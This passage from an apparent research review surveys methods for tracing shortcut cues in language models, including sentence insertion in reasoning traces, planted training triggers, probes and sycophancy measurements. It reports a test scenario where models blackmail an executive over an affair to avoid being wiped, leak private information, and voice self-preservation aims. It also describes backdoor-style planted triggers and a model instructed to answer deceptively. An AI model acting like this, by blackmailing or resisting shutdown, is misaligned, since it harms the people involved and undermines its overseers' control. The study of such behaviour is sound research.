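Experiments that insert whole sentences address the question more directly. Macar and colleagues used a test scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair will wipe it at 5 pm. Reasoning models given this scenario sometimes threaten to reveal the affair. In a second scenario, they sometimes act as whistleblowers and expose private information.

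Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into its reasoning. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they generated many continuations from the insertion point and kept those whose first sentence had the intended meaning. In the blackmail scenario, a second language model then judged the 128 characters on either side of each insertion.

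| Source of the sentence | No local effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed | Effect on the blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | Mostly near zero |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | Mostly near zero |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | Mostly near zero |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | Larger, up to a 100% reduction |

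Plan changes were about equally common for all four sources, although the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from the other sources. The sources differed much more in their effects on the final decision. A researcher who counted only plan changes within 128 characters would conclude that handwritten doubt is about as effective as the model's own. Part of the 65% is probably ordinary variation, since a reasoning model often changes its plan without any insertion.

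In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit its own reasoning. Another explanation is that the resampled sentences contain more relevant content. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" refers to the particular plan the model had just described, while the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. In another test, an AI agent that could see the token probabilities wrote sentences for the model. These still had less effect than resampled ones, which fits both explanations. Matching a phrase on surprise, the control described earlier, may therefore not be enough to make it act like the model's own words.

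The pattern also depends on the task. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had no local effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

A model may also write an idea again after the experimenter removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled from each point where the idea reappeared and counted the rounds until it stopped reappearing. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Traces without them had nearly the same distribution of outcomes as traces with them, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Removing sentences that formed a plan changed the outcomes more.

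The high score for plans needs careful interpretation because the method keeps only traces in which the idea never returns. A trace with no blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever kept the plan out. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing because the same selection would tend to inflate it too. For inserted phrases, repeated resampling could remove the model's own restatements of the professor's opinion, which remain when attention to the original sentence is blocked.

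### Reasoning moved to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues also traced how a hint's effect builds up. They used Chua and Evans's prompts, in which the hint is a professor's opinion, and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more frequent in 40 questions. For each of these, they picked one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

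They cut this reasoning after its first sentence, placed that sentence under the prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations. They then repeated the process, cutting after each later sentence. This corresponds to the combination in the earlier two-by-two table in which a clean prompt precedes reasoning written with the phrase, except that here they measured it at every sentence.

The share of continuations ending in the suggested answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. The model no longer had the hint in its prompt, but the biased reasoning was plausible enough that the model did not immediately reject it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and think the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with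 the hint, which fits that explanation.

The rise in the probability of (B) is not strong evidence that the hint influenced the model, because every selected trace ended in (B), the suggested answer. The probability would also rise as the model read more of a trace that was generated without the hint but happened to end in (B). There is no control set of such traces to show whether the probability rises earlier or more smoothly with the hint.

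Inserting a random sample of hinted traces after the clean prompt, regardless of their answers, would measure how much of the effect the written reasoning accounts for. Suppose the model chooses (B) 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. If it chooses (B) 35% of the time when it continues from the first half of these traces, those halves account for (35 − 20)/(50 − 20) = 50% of the effect.

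Macar and colleagues used something close to this broader sampling in an experiment on job applications. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate, and the prompts for each résumé differed only in the name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each name and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that the model wrote more often for one group of candidates also tended to push the decision in that group's favour, although the correlation was only 0.25. Across eight résumés, the presence or absence of sentence types statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. This figure comes from a regression, so some sentences may accompany a decision that was already likely rather than cause it. Still, the result suggests that a two-word change can affect decisions mainly through many ordinary-looking sentences,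 none of which mentions the change.

### Recovery from inserted errors and noise

Hints are hard for a model to reject because they may be true. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested insertions that a model has more reason to discard. Nine open-weight reasoning models solved problems in mathematics, science and logic. The researchers cut each model's own correct reasoning at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, changed it in one of seven ways, and generated eight continuations. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight were correct.

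The models usually recovered. When their reasoning was changed at the 30% mark, QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3% of problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 94.0%, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion on 65.3%. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's altered reasoning, but the smallest model recovered on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which had written the earlier part. Changes near the start did more damage than later ones.

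Even when the models answered correctly, their reasoning could become much longer. The table gives the median change in reasoning length across the nine models, excluding the inserted text.

| Change to the reasoning | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | +35% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Random characters mixed into a step | +18% |
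| Wrong reasoning step | +16% |
| Correct step by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase of all reasoning so far | −37% |

Medians are safer than averages here because Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote at least 330% more after every kind of change, including the harmless ones.

After most insertions, the models expressed doubt, often with "Wait". The share of sentences expressing doubt rose well above its normal level of 15% and returned there within about five sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models handle the disturbance locally. However, inserting a Wikipedia paragraph typically more than doubled the length of the reasoning, which continued long after the visible doubt had subsided. The effect can therefore seem to last longer when measured by reasoning length than by expressed doubt.

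Paraphrasing kept the meaning but removed most expressions of doubt, leaving them in 6.8% of sentences. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Doubt, length and accuracy fell together, so the experiment doesn't show which decline caused which. Appending "Wait" after the change addresses part of this question. In logic problems, it raised recovery from an unrelated line of reasoning by 20.5 percentage points at the 10% mark and 6.7 points at the 90% mark, but it raised recovery from a wrong step by less than one point. The test had no comparison word, so the gain could come from any interruption.

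These recovery rates are probably an upper limit for inserted phrases in general. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved, and correct reasoning usually remained in the text before the change. A model can use that reasoning to catch a false calculation, but not to check a claim that a professor prefers (B). The smallest model would fail some of these problems on a second attempt even with no insertion, so random sampling may explain some of its failures.

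### When to measure

A single measurement can catch a change that lasts only a sentence or two. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning models after every sentence and forced an answer. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's preferred answer switched an average of 3.6 times per trace. About twice per trace, the model left an answer and returned to it within three sentences. On problems with numerical answers, the average was 7.2 switches.

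Datta and colleagues removed these brief flips by accepting a new answer only after it had held for several consecutive sentences. With a threshold of three, the sequence A A A B A A B B B has one switch instead of three. Smoothing reduced the averages for Qwen3-4B to 0.6 and 1.6. It also delays detection, since the method accepts B two sentences after the final run of Bs begins. Because forced answers also understate the importance of early sentences, a smoothed sequence can still make a phrase's influence appear later than it occurs.

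Testing individual sentences can miss an effect that accumulates gradually. Suppose a hint makes the wrong answer one percentage point more probable with each of 30 sentences. With 100 continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference can be about 7 points, so a test of any one sentence would almost certainly miss the effect, while the total of 30 points would be obvious. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 20,000 continuations on each side. Measuring the accumulated difference at a few stages, such as just after the phrase, midway through the reasoning and just before the answer, requires far fewer continuations.

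Experiments should measure internal activations at the same points. A large difference just after the phrase may come from a sentence that the model later overrides, as often happened with handwritten doubt, while a small difference may be the first of many small shifts. If an experiment can take only one reading and aims to explain the final answer, the token just before that answer is a better place to measure than just after the phrase. The experiment should also include enough complete continuations to show how often the answer changes.

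## What can these measurements reveal about shortcut features?

A change in activations that lasts until the answer shows that a phrase affected the model, but the phrase may still have been good evidence. Five tests help decide whether an internal representation counts as a shortcut feature.

| Test | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The cue has no bearing on the correct answer |
| Direction | The cue moves answers in a consistent direction |
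| Response | The representation responds to the cue in many contexts |
| Removal | Removing the representation removes the effect and spares ordinary ability |
| Transfer | The result holds for new wordings and new items |

The direction test excludes phrases that have a large effect but don't favour any answer, such as one that raises the answer gap by 1.5 nats on half of the items and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest. The intervention must also leave the model's ordinary ability intact. Otherwise, reducing the model to guessing would count as a success, because it also stops the phrase from having any effect.

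### The professor's sentence

"A professor thinks the answer is (B)" probably passes the direction test, since it raises the probability of (B). It is harder to show that the phrase is irrelevant to the correct answer, because the prompt doesn't say how often the professor has been right.

An experimenter could state the professor's track record in the prompt. A professor who is right 25% of the time on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so the professor's opinion should not affect the model's answer. Suppose the sentence giving that opinion lowers the gap by 1.48 nats when no record is stated and by 0.50 nats when the 25% record is stated. The 0.50 nats can't be a response to evidence, unless the model failed to take in the stated record. Yao and colleagues found that merely naming an option raises its probability, which suggests that some shift would remain.

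The removal test is ambiguous for the same reason. Disabling Llama's opinion heads reduced agreement with wrong opinions and did little harm on prompts without an opinion. But the same heads may also carry good advice, which a model should use. The test should therefore include questions on which a reliable professor is right. If disabling the heads reduces agreement with that professor too, they carry useful evidence as well as any shortcut.

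### Actor names in film reviews

Researchers who plant a cue in the training data know in advance that it is irrelevant to the task. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They edited about 0.3% of the training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 reviews, using three versions of each: one with the original actor's name and one with each of the planted names.

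| Accuracy on | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. Even names that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points when they appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews.

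To find the components involved, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the planted name with common names of the same gender and token length. They used path patching, which passes a patched activation only to chosen later components, to separate its direct effect on the output from its indirect effects. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effects. The strongest attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output at the last position favoured the planted label. The heads depended mainly on the first layer's MLP at the name's tokens.

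The name planted in negative reviews caused a 19.5-point drop on positive reviews and a 16.6-point gain on negative ones. Copying only this route into runs with a random name reproduced 11.0 points of the drop and 11.4 points of the gain, so the route is a large part of the mechanism but not all of it.

Disabling the heads did well on the removal test, cutting the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6 while changing accuracy with the original names by less than one point. The remaining loss was 0.8 points on positive reviews and 11.3 on negative ones. The main patching experiment used only positive reviews with a misleading name, and a separate run on negative reviews identified a partly different set of heads, which may explain the gap.

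The experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues shows that the activations at the name already favour a label. This is a narrower claim than their other conclusion, that the model decides before it has processed the whole review. The heads write to the last position, where the whole review is available, and their output is added to that of every other head. Causal attention keeps what they read at the name from depending on later words, but it does the same for every word in the review, including "terrible". To test whether the model bypasses the rest of the review, one could make the later text more strongly positive or negative and check how much the heads' influence on the answer shrinks.

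### Drug-name endings

The cues that Mo and colleagues studied were not planted by experimenters. Naming authorities standardise drug-name endings so that they indicate a drug's class, and models encounter them in ordinary training text. The study's combinations of real and invented name parts also give a score for the ending alone:

ending score = [p(real ending only) − p(neither real)] / [p(both real) − p(neither real)]

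For example, a model might assign the correct definition a probability of 0.90 for the real drug name, 0.70 when only the ending is real, and 0.20 when neither part is real. The score is then (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.71, so the ending accounts for most of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug.

In a multiple-choice test of 653 drugs, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 120 drugs, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 206. Another 384 and 250 drugs, respectively, gave no reliable signal. When Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their answers for 70 drugs where the ending mainly drove the answer, each model gave the right definition but mentioned the ending in only one to three cases.

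The patching experiment used 168 sets of prompts covering 56 endings. Within each set, the real and invented names had the same number of tokens, as did the full prompts. The experiment included only sets in which the real name raised the target probability by more than 0.1, so the results apply to names that the model clearly responds to.

Copying activations from names with a real ending into runs where neither part of the name was real raised the probability of the matching answer. The effect was strongest at the name's last token, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and later at the final token of the prompt. Copying from names with only a real stem had much less effect. The ending alone reproduced most of the real name's effect for drugs that the model recognised from the ending, but not for drugs that it recognised from the whole name.

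Mo and colleagues then trained a single direction at the name's last token to control whether OLMo accepted an invented drug. In tests on 150 held-out names, pushing against the direction at layer 8 changed the model's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of strongly accepted names, and pushing along it made the model accept 76% of strongly rejected ones. A random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the representation controls the answer, but they report no check of the model's ordinary abilities after steering. Suppressing the direction might also stop the model from recognising real drugs that it knows mainly by their endings.

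Whether the cue is relevant depends on the question. The ending "-cillin" is good evidence that a drug is an antibiotic, but it doesn't distinguish one antibiotic from another. When asked whether antazoline treats allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo described the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug. Antazoline's ending score in this open-ended task was 2.27, which means invented names with the same ending raised the model's acceptance more than twice as much as the real name did. The ending works as a shortcut here, although it could help with a question about drug class.

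The study is less clear about transfer. Mo and colleagues attached each ending to ten invented stems. They conclude in the main text that few endings have a stable effect, but in an appendix they describe stable effects as widespread in OLMo.

### A language switch planted in training

Gaperon's developers planted both the Latin phrase that switches the models' output to French and another phrase that switches it to German. Both are harmless and intended for research. Because researchers know the exact phrases, they can compare them with close imitations.

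Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, made ten fake Latin triggers for each real one, with the same number of tokens in each word. They placed the phrases after English passages and tested models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They took each attention head's average output with the real trigger, patched it into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more probable the first French or German token became. They also identified the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text, by patching from runs with a French or German context into runs with the same context in English.

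Lasnier and colleagues then compared the ten strongest heads for the trigger with the ten strongest for ordinary language. The two sets shared three to six heads (an overlap index of 0.18 to 0.43), while two random sets would usually share none. They conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components instead of forming a separate mechanism. In support of this, the most shared head in each model usually wrote a similar vector for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language.

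Removing the trigger's effect without harming ordinary language ability is difficult because both rely on some of the same heads. Disabling these shared heads made German continuations less predictable for the model, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German context. In the two larger models, the same procedure hardly affected French in either case. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive training on French gave these models other ways to produce it.

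Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with the same tokens in scrambled order. The model favored French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% with the scrambled one. Patching the last position showed that information about the trigger reached that position mainly in layers 3 to 7, which fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that this information forms early in the network. The final layer's MLP accounted for about 62% of the effect on the output.

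In between, the switch still depended on the last position, but no MLP strengthened the signal. Attention in layer 17 contributed about another 22%, but this varied greatly between prompts. Layer 17 also contains one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both triggers.

The signal's location is therefore clear, but Kulumba and colleagues couldn't remove the signal cleanly. Corrupting the last trigger position sometimes produced nonsense, and they didn't measure the damage to ordinary French. The results also depended on what replaced the trigger. Replacing its embeddings with random noise produced broken text in six of the ten cases examined. Measured recovery at layer 3 was 47% when common English words replaced the trigger and 1% when noise did, although the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at later layers.

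### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Actor names | Drug endings | Language trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Pass | Depends on the question | Pass |
| Direction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Response | Pass | Pass for selected names | Pass |
| Removal | Pass, with some effect left | Effect controlled, ability untested | Fail |
| Transfer | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The trigger meets the irrelevance criterion even though it predicted French in the training data, because a person who includes it in English text has given no reason to change language. The actors' names also meet it, because they are associated with the label only in the edited training set.

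None of the three cases fully passes the transfer test. Eshuijs and colleagues found the same general pattern with four pairs of actors, but they used only one kind of text and trained a new model for each pair. Mo and colleagues held out invented stems, which doesn't show that the direction works for endings it wasn't trained on. The French trigger kept working in 70 to 97% of cases when Kulumba and colleagues rearranged its words, but a fixed phrase has no paraphrases to test. The actor names come closest to passing every test, but they are also the most artificial of the three cues.

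### Readable but not used

A representation can respond to a cue in every context without affecting the answer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and later layers use only the second. If the cue changes only the first, a probe can detect the cue perfectly, but erasing the first coordinate leaves the output unchanged.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could decode and what affected the output in image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that contained objects could change the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count there. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately at those positions, but patching them had no effect, apparently because attention no longer carried the information to the position that produces the answer.

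The language trigger caused the model to switch to French, but probes for French did not detect its signal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that this signal lies in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French. Their own check weakens this explanation, because the direction for French varied so much between sentence pairs in the relevant layers that there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes were also trained to separate French sentences from English ones, and the triggered prompt was still mostly English, so a probe that classified it as English may have been right about the text so far. A probe trained on English passages that continue in French would better test whether the coming switch can be read from the activations.

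Conversely, a model's activations can contain the correct value when its output is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of trials in which the model output a wrong one. The information was present, but a probe trained to find it could succeed even if the model's own output step couldn't use it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two properties in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer deceptively about factual statements. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they matched the weights of a probe for truth and, separately, by how strongly the gap between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

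Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. This comparison is biased towards the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output. Ranking the features on one half of the data and testing them on the other narrowed the difference to 12.2% against 8.5%. A feature's weight in a probe is therefore a poor guide to its influence, although the features that ranked highly only for the probe still had more effect than random ones.

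*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when each property develops during training. Across six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved training stages, probes identified the chosen variables almost perfectly from the earliest stage tested. Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of size and stage. At the earliest stages, the larger models' answers were barely better than chance, so the probes may have been detecting something in the prompt's wording. The models may still use the variable despite the steering result, because the direction that best separates two groups need not be the one that later layers use.

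Removing the probed direction is a more informative check than probe accuracy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier method by Elazar and colleagues that removes this direction and measures the change in the model's performance. The method can still miss a shortcut if the activation contains the cue twice. If both coordinates in the example carry the cue, a probe may put all its weight on the first. Removing the first coordinate then has no effect, even though the model uses the cue through the second.

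### Why one shortcut may involve several components

The professor's cue names option (B), endorses it and attributes the endorsement to an expert, and the model may represent each of these parts separately. If so, removing a direction for expertise would leave the effect of naming (B) in place.

A representation also changes as it moves through the network. Many early heads gather the French trigger's tokens, and a late MLP turns the result into French. No early head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%. A researcher who tested heads one at a time could conclude that none mattered. A direction that detects a cue at one layer may be useless at another. In Mo and colleagues' experiment, a direction trained at layer 23 had almost no effect on whether the model accepted an invented drug.

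The simplest way to build a direction, taking the average difference between accepted and rejected names, can miss part of the shortcut. When Mo and colleagues tried this at layer 8, the direction made the model accept only 30% of the strongly rejected names, compared with 76% for the trained direction.

Eshuijs and colleagues report that a few heads accounted for most of the effect when the names were common in training, but that the effect was spread across more components as the names became rarer. They suggest that a model develops dedicated components for cues that appear often in training. For the rarest names, a simpler explanation is that there was so little effect to trace that patching would mostly pick up noise. At frequencies of 0.01 and 0.03%, the names of the two actors used in that comparison changed accuracy on negative reviews by less than 4 points, and the misleading name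 didn't lower it.

It is therefore better to remove progressively larger sets of components, as Chen and colleagues did with attention heads, and to record both the cue's remaining effect and the model's ordinary accuracy. Removing random sets of the same size shows how much of the decline comes from general damage. If the cue's effect disappears only when ordinary accuracy also collapses, the components don't isolate a shortcut.

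### Searching for unknown cues

In all three cases, researchers found only shortcuts they had planted or already suspected. Eshuijs and colleagues inserted the names, the Gaperon developers planted the triggers, and Mo and colleagues used published lists of drug-name endings to decide where to look. Paired runs have the same limitation, since somebody has to choose the phrase to insert.

Planted cues are still needed to check the methods. Without a known cue, a researcher can't tell whether a method that finds nothing has failed or there was nothing to find. But planted cues can't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary models or what they usually look like. In the main experiments of Eshuijs and colleagues, the names always matched the label in training. A natural cue is likely to be less consistent and to overlap with useful information, which would make it harder to isolate.

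Some methods start from the activations and propose a cue. Eshuijs and colleagues developed one from their patching results. They select the heads whose output most favours one label over the other, and score each token i as

score(i) = sum over selected heads of (attention weight on i) × (label preference of i's value)

The label preference is how much an attention head's transformed value vector for a token raises one label's logit relative to the other's. A token scores highly only if the heads attend to it and it has a label preference. The method takes a single forward pass and doesn't need a list of suspected words.

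Eshuijs and colleagues tested the method by comparing scores for the planted name with scores for a random name in the same reviews. The method separated the two better than a standard gradient-based method. It ranked them about as well as LIME, which perturbs the text many times, and left a wider gap between the two groups of scores. But they compared only the tokens of the names, so the test doesn't show how often the planted name would stand out among all the words of a review. When the cue is unknown, the method also has to avoid flagging too many harmless words.

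In a few reviews without planted names, the highest scores fell on the "10" in "4/10" and on part of "Tarantino". These examples are suggestive, but a rating of 4 out of 10 is good evidence that a review is negative, so it fails the irrelevance test. The director's name is a more plausible shortcut. A simple next step would be to replace it with other directors' names and check whether the label changes, but Eshuijs and colleagues don't report doing this. They warn that a full stop could score highly because its activations contain information from the whole sentence.

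Sparse autoencoders allow a broader search because they can be trained without specifying a cue. *Position* (2025) argues for using them to discover unknown concepts. A researcher could look for features that are more active when a model gives a particular wrong answer, read the texts that activate them, and guess what the cue is. The researcher could then test the guess by inserting the suspected cue into new texts and using the paired runs described earlier.

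A guess about what a feature represents can easily be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders tend to represent a simple recurring cue and leave out the more complex behaviour that accompanies it. A feature that seems to represent reasoning may only detect a word that often appears in reasoning. Steering with that feature can make the model write the word more often, which can seem to confirm that the feature represents reasoning. This tendency might help in a search for shortcuts, since the researcher is looking for a simple recurring cue. But finding a feature that represents the cue doesn't show that the cue affects the answer, and Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that many readable features have little influence.

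Testing many features also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 16,384 features that have no real effect, about 800 will pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. The researcher therefore needs to confirm any feature found this way on new examples.

The evidence that these measurements can discover unknown cues is much weaker than the evidence that they can trace known ones. The method of Eshuijs and colleagues works on planted names whose location is given, and its results on natural text consist of a handful of examples. A blind trial would be more convincing. One group would plant cues of varying frequency and reliability in some models and none in others, and a second group would search for cues without knowing which models had them. The trial would measure the share of planted cues found and the number of false alarms in the models that had none.

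## How well do internal and behavioural measures agree?

Agreement depends partly on the behavioural measure. The most common one, the flip rate, counts only changes large enough to overturn an answer's lead. A phrase that reduces a lead from 3 nats to 1 flips nothing, although it cuts the odds from about 20:1 to 2.7:1, while a phrase that takes 0.2 nats from a lead of 0.1 flips the answer. An internal measure that registered a large change in the first case and a small one in the second would disagree with the flip rate in both cases, although it would be more accurate.

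### What a flip rate leaves out

Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing items that start with similar leads. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly, sorted them by how far the correct answer led the wrong answer that the phrase would name, and divided them into fifths. They then inserted "I think the answer is X". The push (the reduction in the lead) differed between fifths by at most a factor of three, while the initial lead grew several-fold. The flip rate fell steeply from the first fifth to the last, so it mainly reflected the initial lead.

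Sorting the questions the same way gave a different pattern when the sentence came as a reply to the model's answer. The instruction-tuned models then switched to X on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52% when the sentence came before the question. The tuned OLMo-2 models switched on every question in the fifth with the largest leads. Most of the tuned models gave up answers with large leads almost as often as answers with small ones, so Yao and colleagues conclude that these models comply with the user instead of weighing evidence.

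The flip rates alone don't establish compliance, because strong enough evidence would also flip all five groups. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting lead. The size of the required push is a better argument for compliance. Overturning a lead of 7 nats is reasonable only if the user is about 1,100 times as likely to name X when X is correct as when the model's answer is correct. There are no grounds for assuming such a ratio when the user gives no reason and has no known track record.

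Closed models rarely provide the log-probabilities that this method needs. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used repeated sampling instead. In about 760,000 replays, they gave eleven closed models a question, an answer the model had usually written itself, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. They then subtracted how often the model changed its answer when given the same text without the user's line. This correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems without any pressure.

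On 240 moral questions, the ranking of the models by flip rate depended on the kind of line inserted. A line that stated the opposite opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion raised it by only 4.7. For Haiku 4.5, the stated opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and the mild challenge by 21.7. Across ten models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of line was −0.01. This fits the internal evidence from Llama, where Chen and colleagues found partly different attention heads for a stated opinion and for "Are you sure?", although no study has measured both internal and behavioural effects in the same model. When the models had to answer yes or no, however, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how Huang and Zhang handled a general shift towards "no".

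A flip can also be an improvement, but a flip rate counts it the same as a change for the worse. On the arithmetic problems, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones, while Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Sonnet often recalculated when challenged. Under the lines that prompted the most recalculation, at least 84.6% of the replies that recalculated ended on the correct side. Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work.

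Sampling is a coarse substitute for log-probabilities. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each moral question and found much larger effects where the draws were nearly evenly split. For Claude Sonnet 5, the inserted opinion raised the flip rate by 91.7 points on those questions and by 17.5 points on questions where all 21 draws agreed. But 21 identical draws are compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other answer, a log-probability gap of only about 1.9 nats. Some answers that looked certain may therefore have been easy to flip.

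### Physics problems with an irrelevant detail

The most direct test of agreement takes internal and behavioural measurements on the same items. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) does this with DECOY, a set of 155 families of physics problems. Each family contains four versions of one problem that differ only in the value of one detail. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the correct answer, 36 J, all four times. But the log-probability of that answer is 1.03 nats lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, making it 2.8 times less probable.

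The detail appears in all four versions, so DECOY measures the effect of changing its value, not of inserting it. For most families, a computer algebra program proves that the detail is irrelevant by checking that its symbol does not occur in the solution. The other 15 families restate a quantity in different units, such as 0.2 kW for 200 W. The answer stays the same, but the model has to convert the units, so lower confidence is not evidence of a shortcut. Only five of these 15 families are in the main results.

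A family's sensitivity is the largest fall in the correct answer's log-probability between the first version and any of the other three. Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if the fall is at least 0.5 nats, a threshold they set before training any probes. Of the 140 labelled families, Qwen was sensitive on 70 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32. Both models were sensitive on 25 families, which is most of Llama's 32 and more than the 16 expected if the two sets were unrelated. Sensitivity therefore depends on the problem as well as the model, although Mishra and colleagues emphasise how small the overlap is.

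Because the score is the largest of three falls, random variation raises it. If the log-probabilities varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, families would score about 0.5 nats on average even if the detail had no consistent effect on the answer. Qwen's average was higher, at 1.4 nats, and an irrelevant number close to the answer triggered some of the largest falls, even when it described a different quantity. For example, a wall temperature of 18 °C in a problem whose answer is 18 N lowered the log-probability by 2.3 nats.

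A high sensitivity score doesn't necessarily mean that a detail matters for what the model writes, because some large falls in log-probability concern answers that the model would almost never give. In one family, the correct torque is 6.928 N·m, and the text also mentions the torque of an unconnected system. Changing that irrelevant value from 3.5 to 6.9 lowered the correct answer's log-probability in Qwen from −45.5 to −55.6 nats, but Qwen was wrong in all four versions. Formatting may explain part of the low starting value, because the scored text gave the unit as "N\*m" while Qwen wrote "N.m". In the same family, Llama wrote 8 N·m every time, so its flip rate was zero, although the correct answer's log-probability fell by 2 nats.

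### The probe and output entropy

Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from Qwen's activations whether a family would be sensitive. The probe's input is the residual stream at the last prompt token in layer 18 of 28, averaged over the four versions. They tested the probe on each of the 135 families in the comparison after training it on the other 134. They also tested predictors that use only the text or the model's outputs.

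The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sensitive family higher than a randomly chosen stable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Predictor | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for whether the answer is correct | Activations | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity | Activations | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next token | Output probabilities | 0.727 |
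| Comparison of two versions | Two outputs | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | Prompt | 0.651 |
| Chain of thought | Generated text | 0.599 |
| Judgment by a language model | A second model | 0.480 |

The probe ranked a sensitive family above a stable one about three times in four. This measures agreement more directly than the 0.761 correlation between CKA and output changes, which compared models, or the weak correlations between attention and resampling, which concerned later sentences. However, the probe's advantage over entropy is too small to distinguish from zero with these data. Mishra and colleagues repeatedly resampled the families and scored both predictors on each sample. The difference was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. If the true difference is 0.033, narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would require about ten times as many families, or roughly 1,400.

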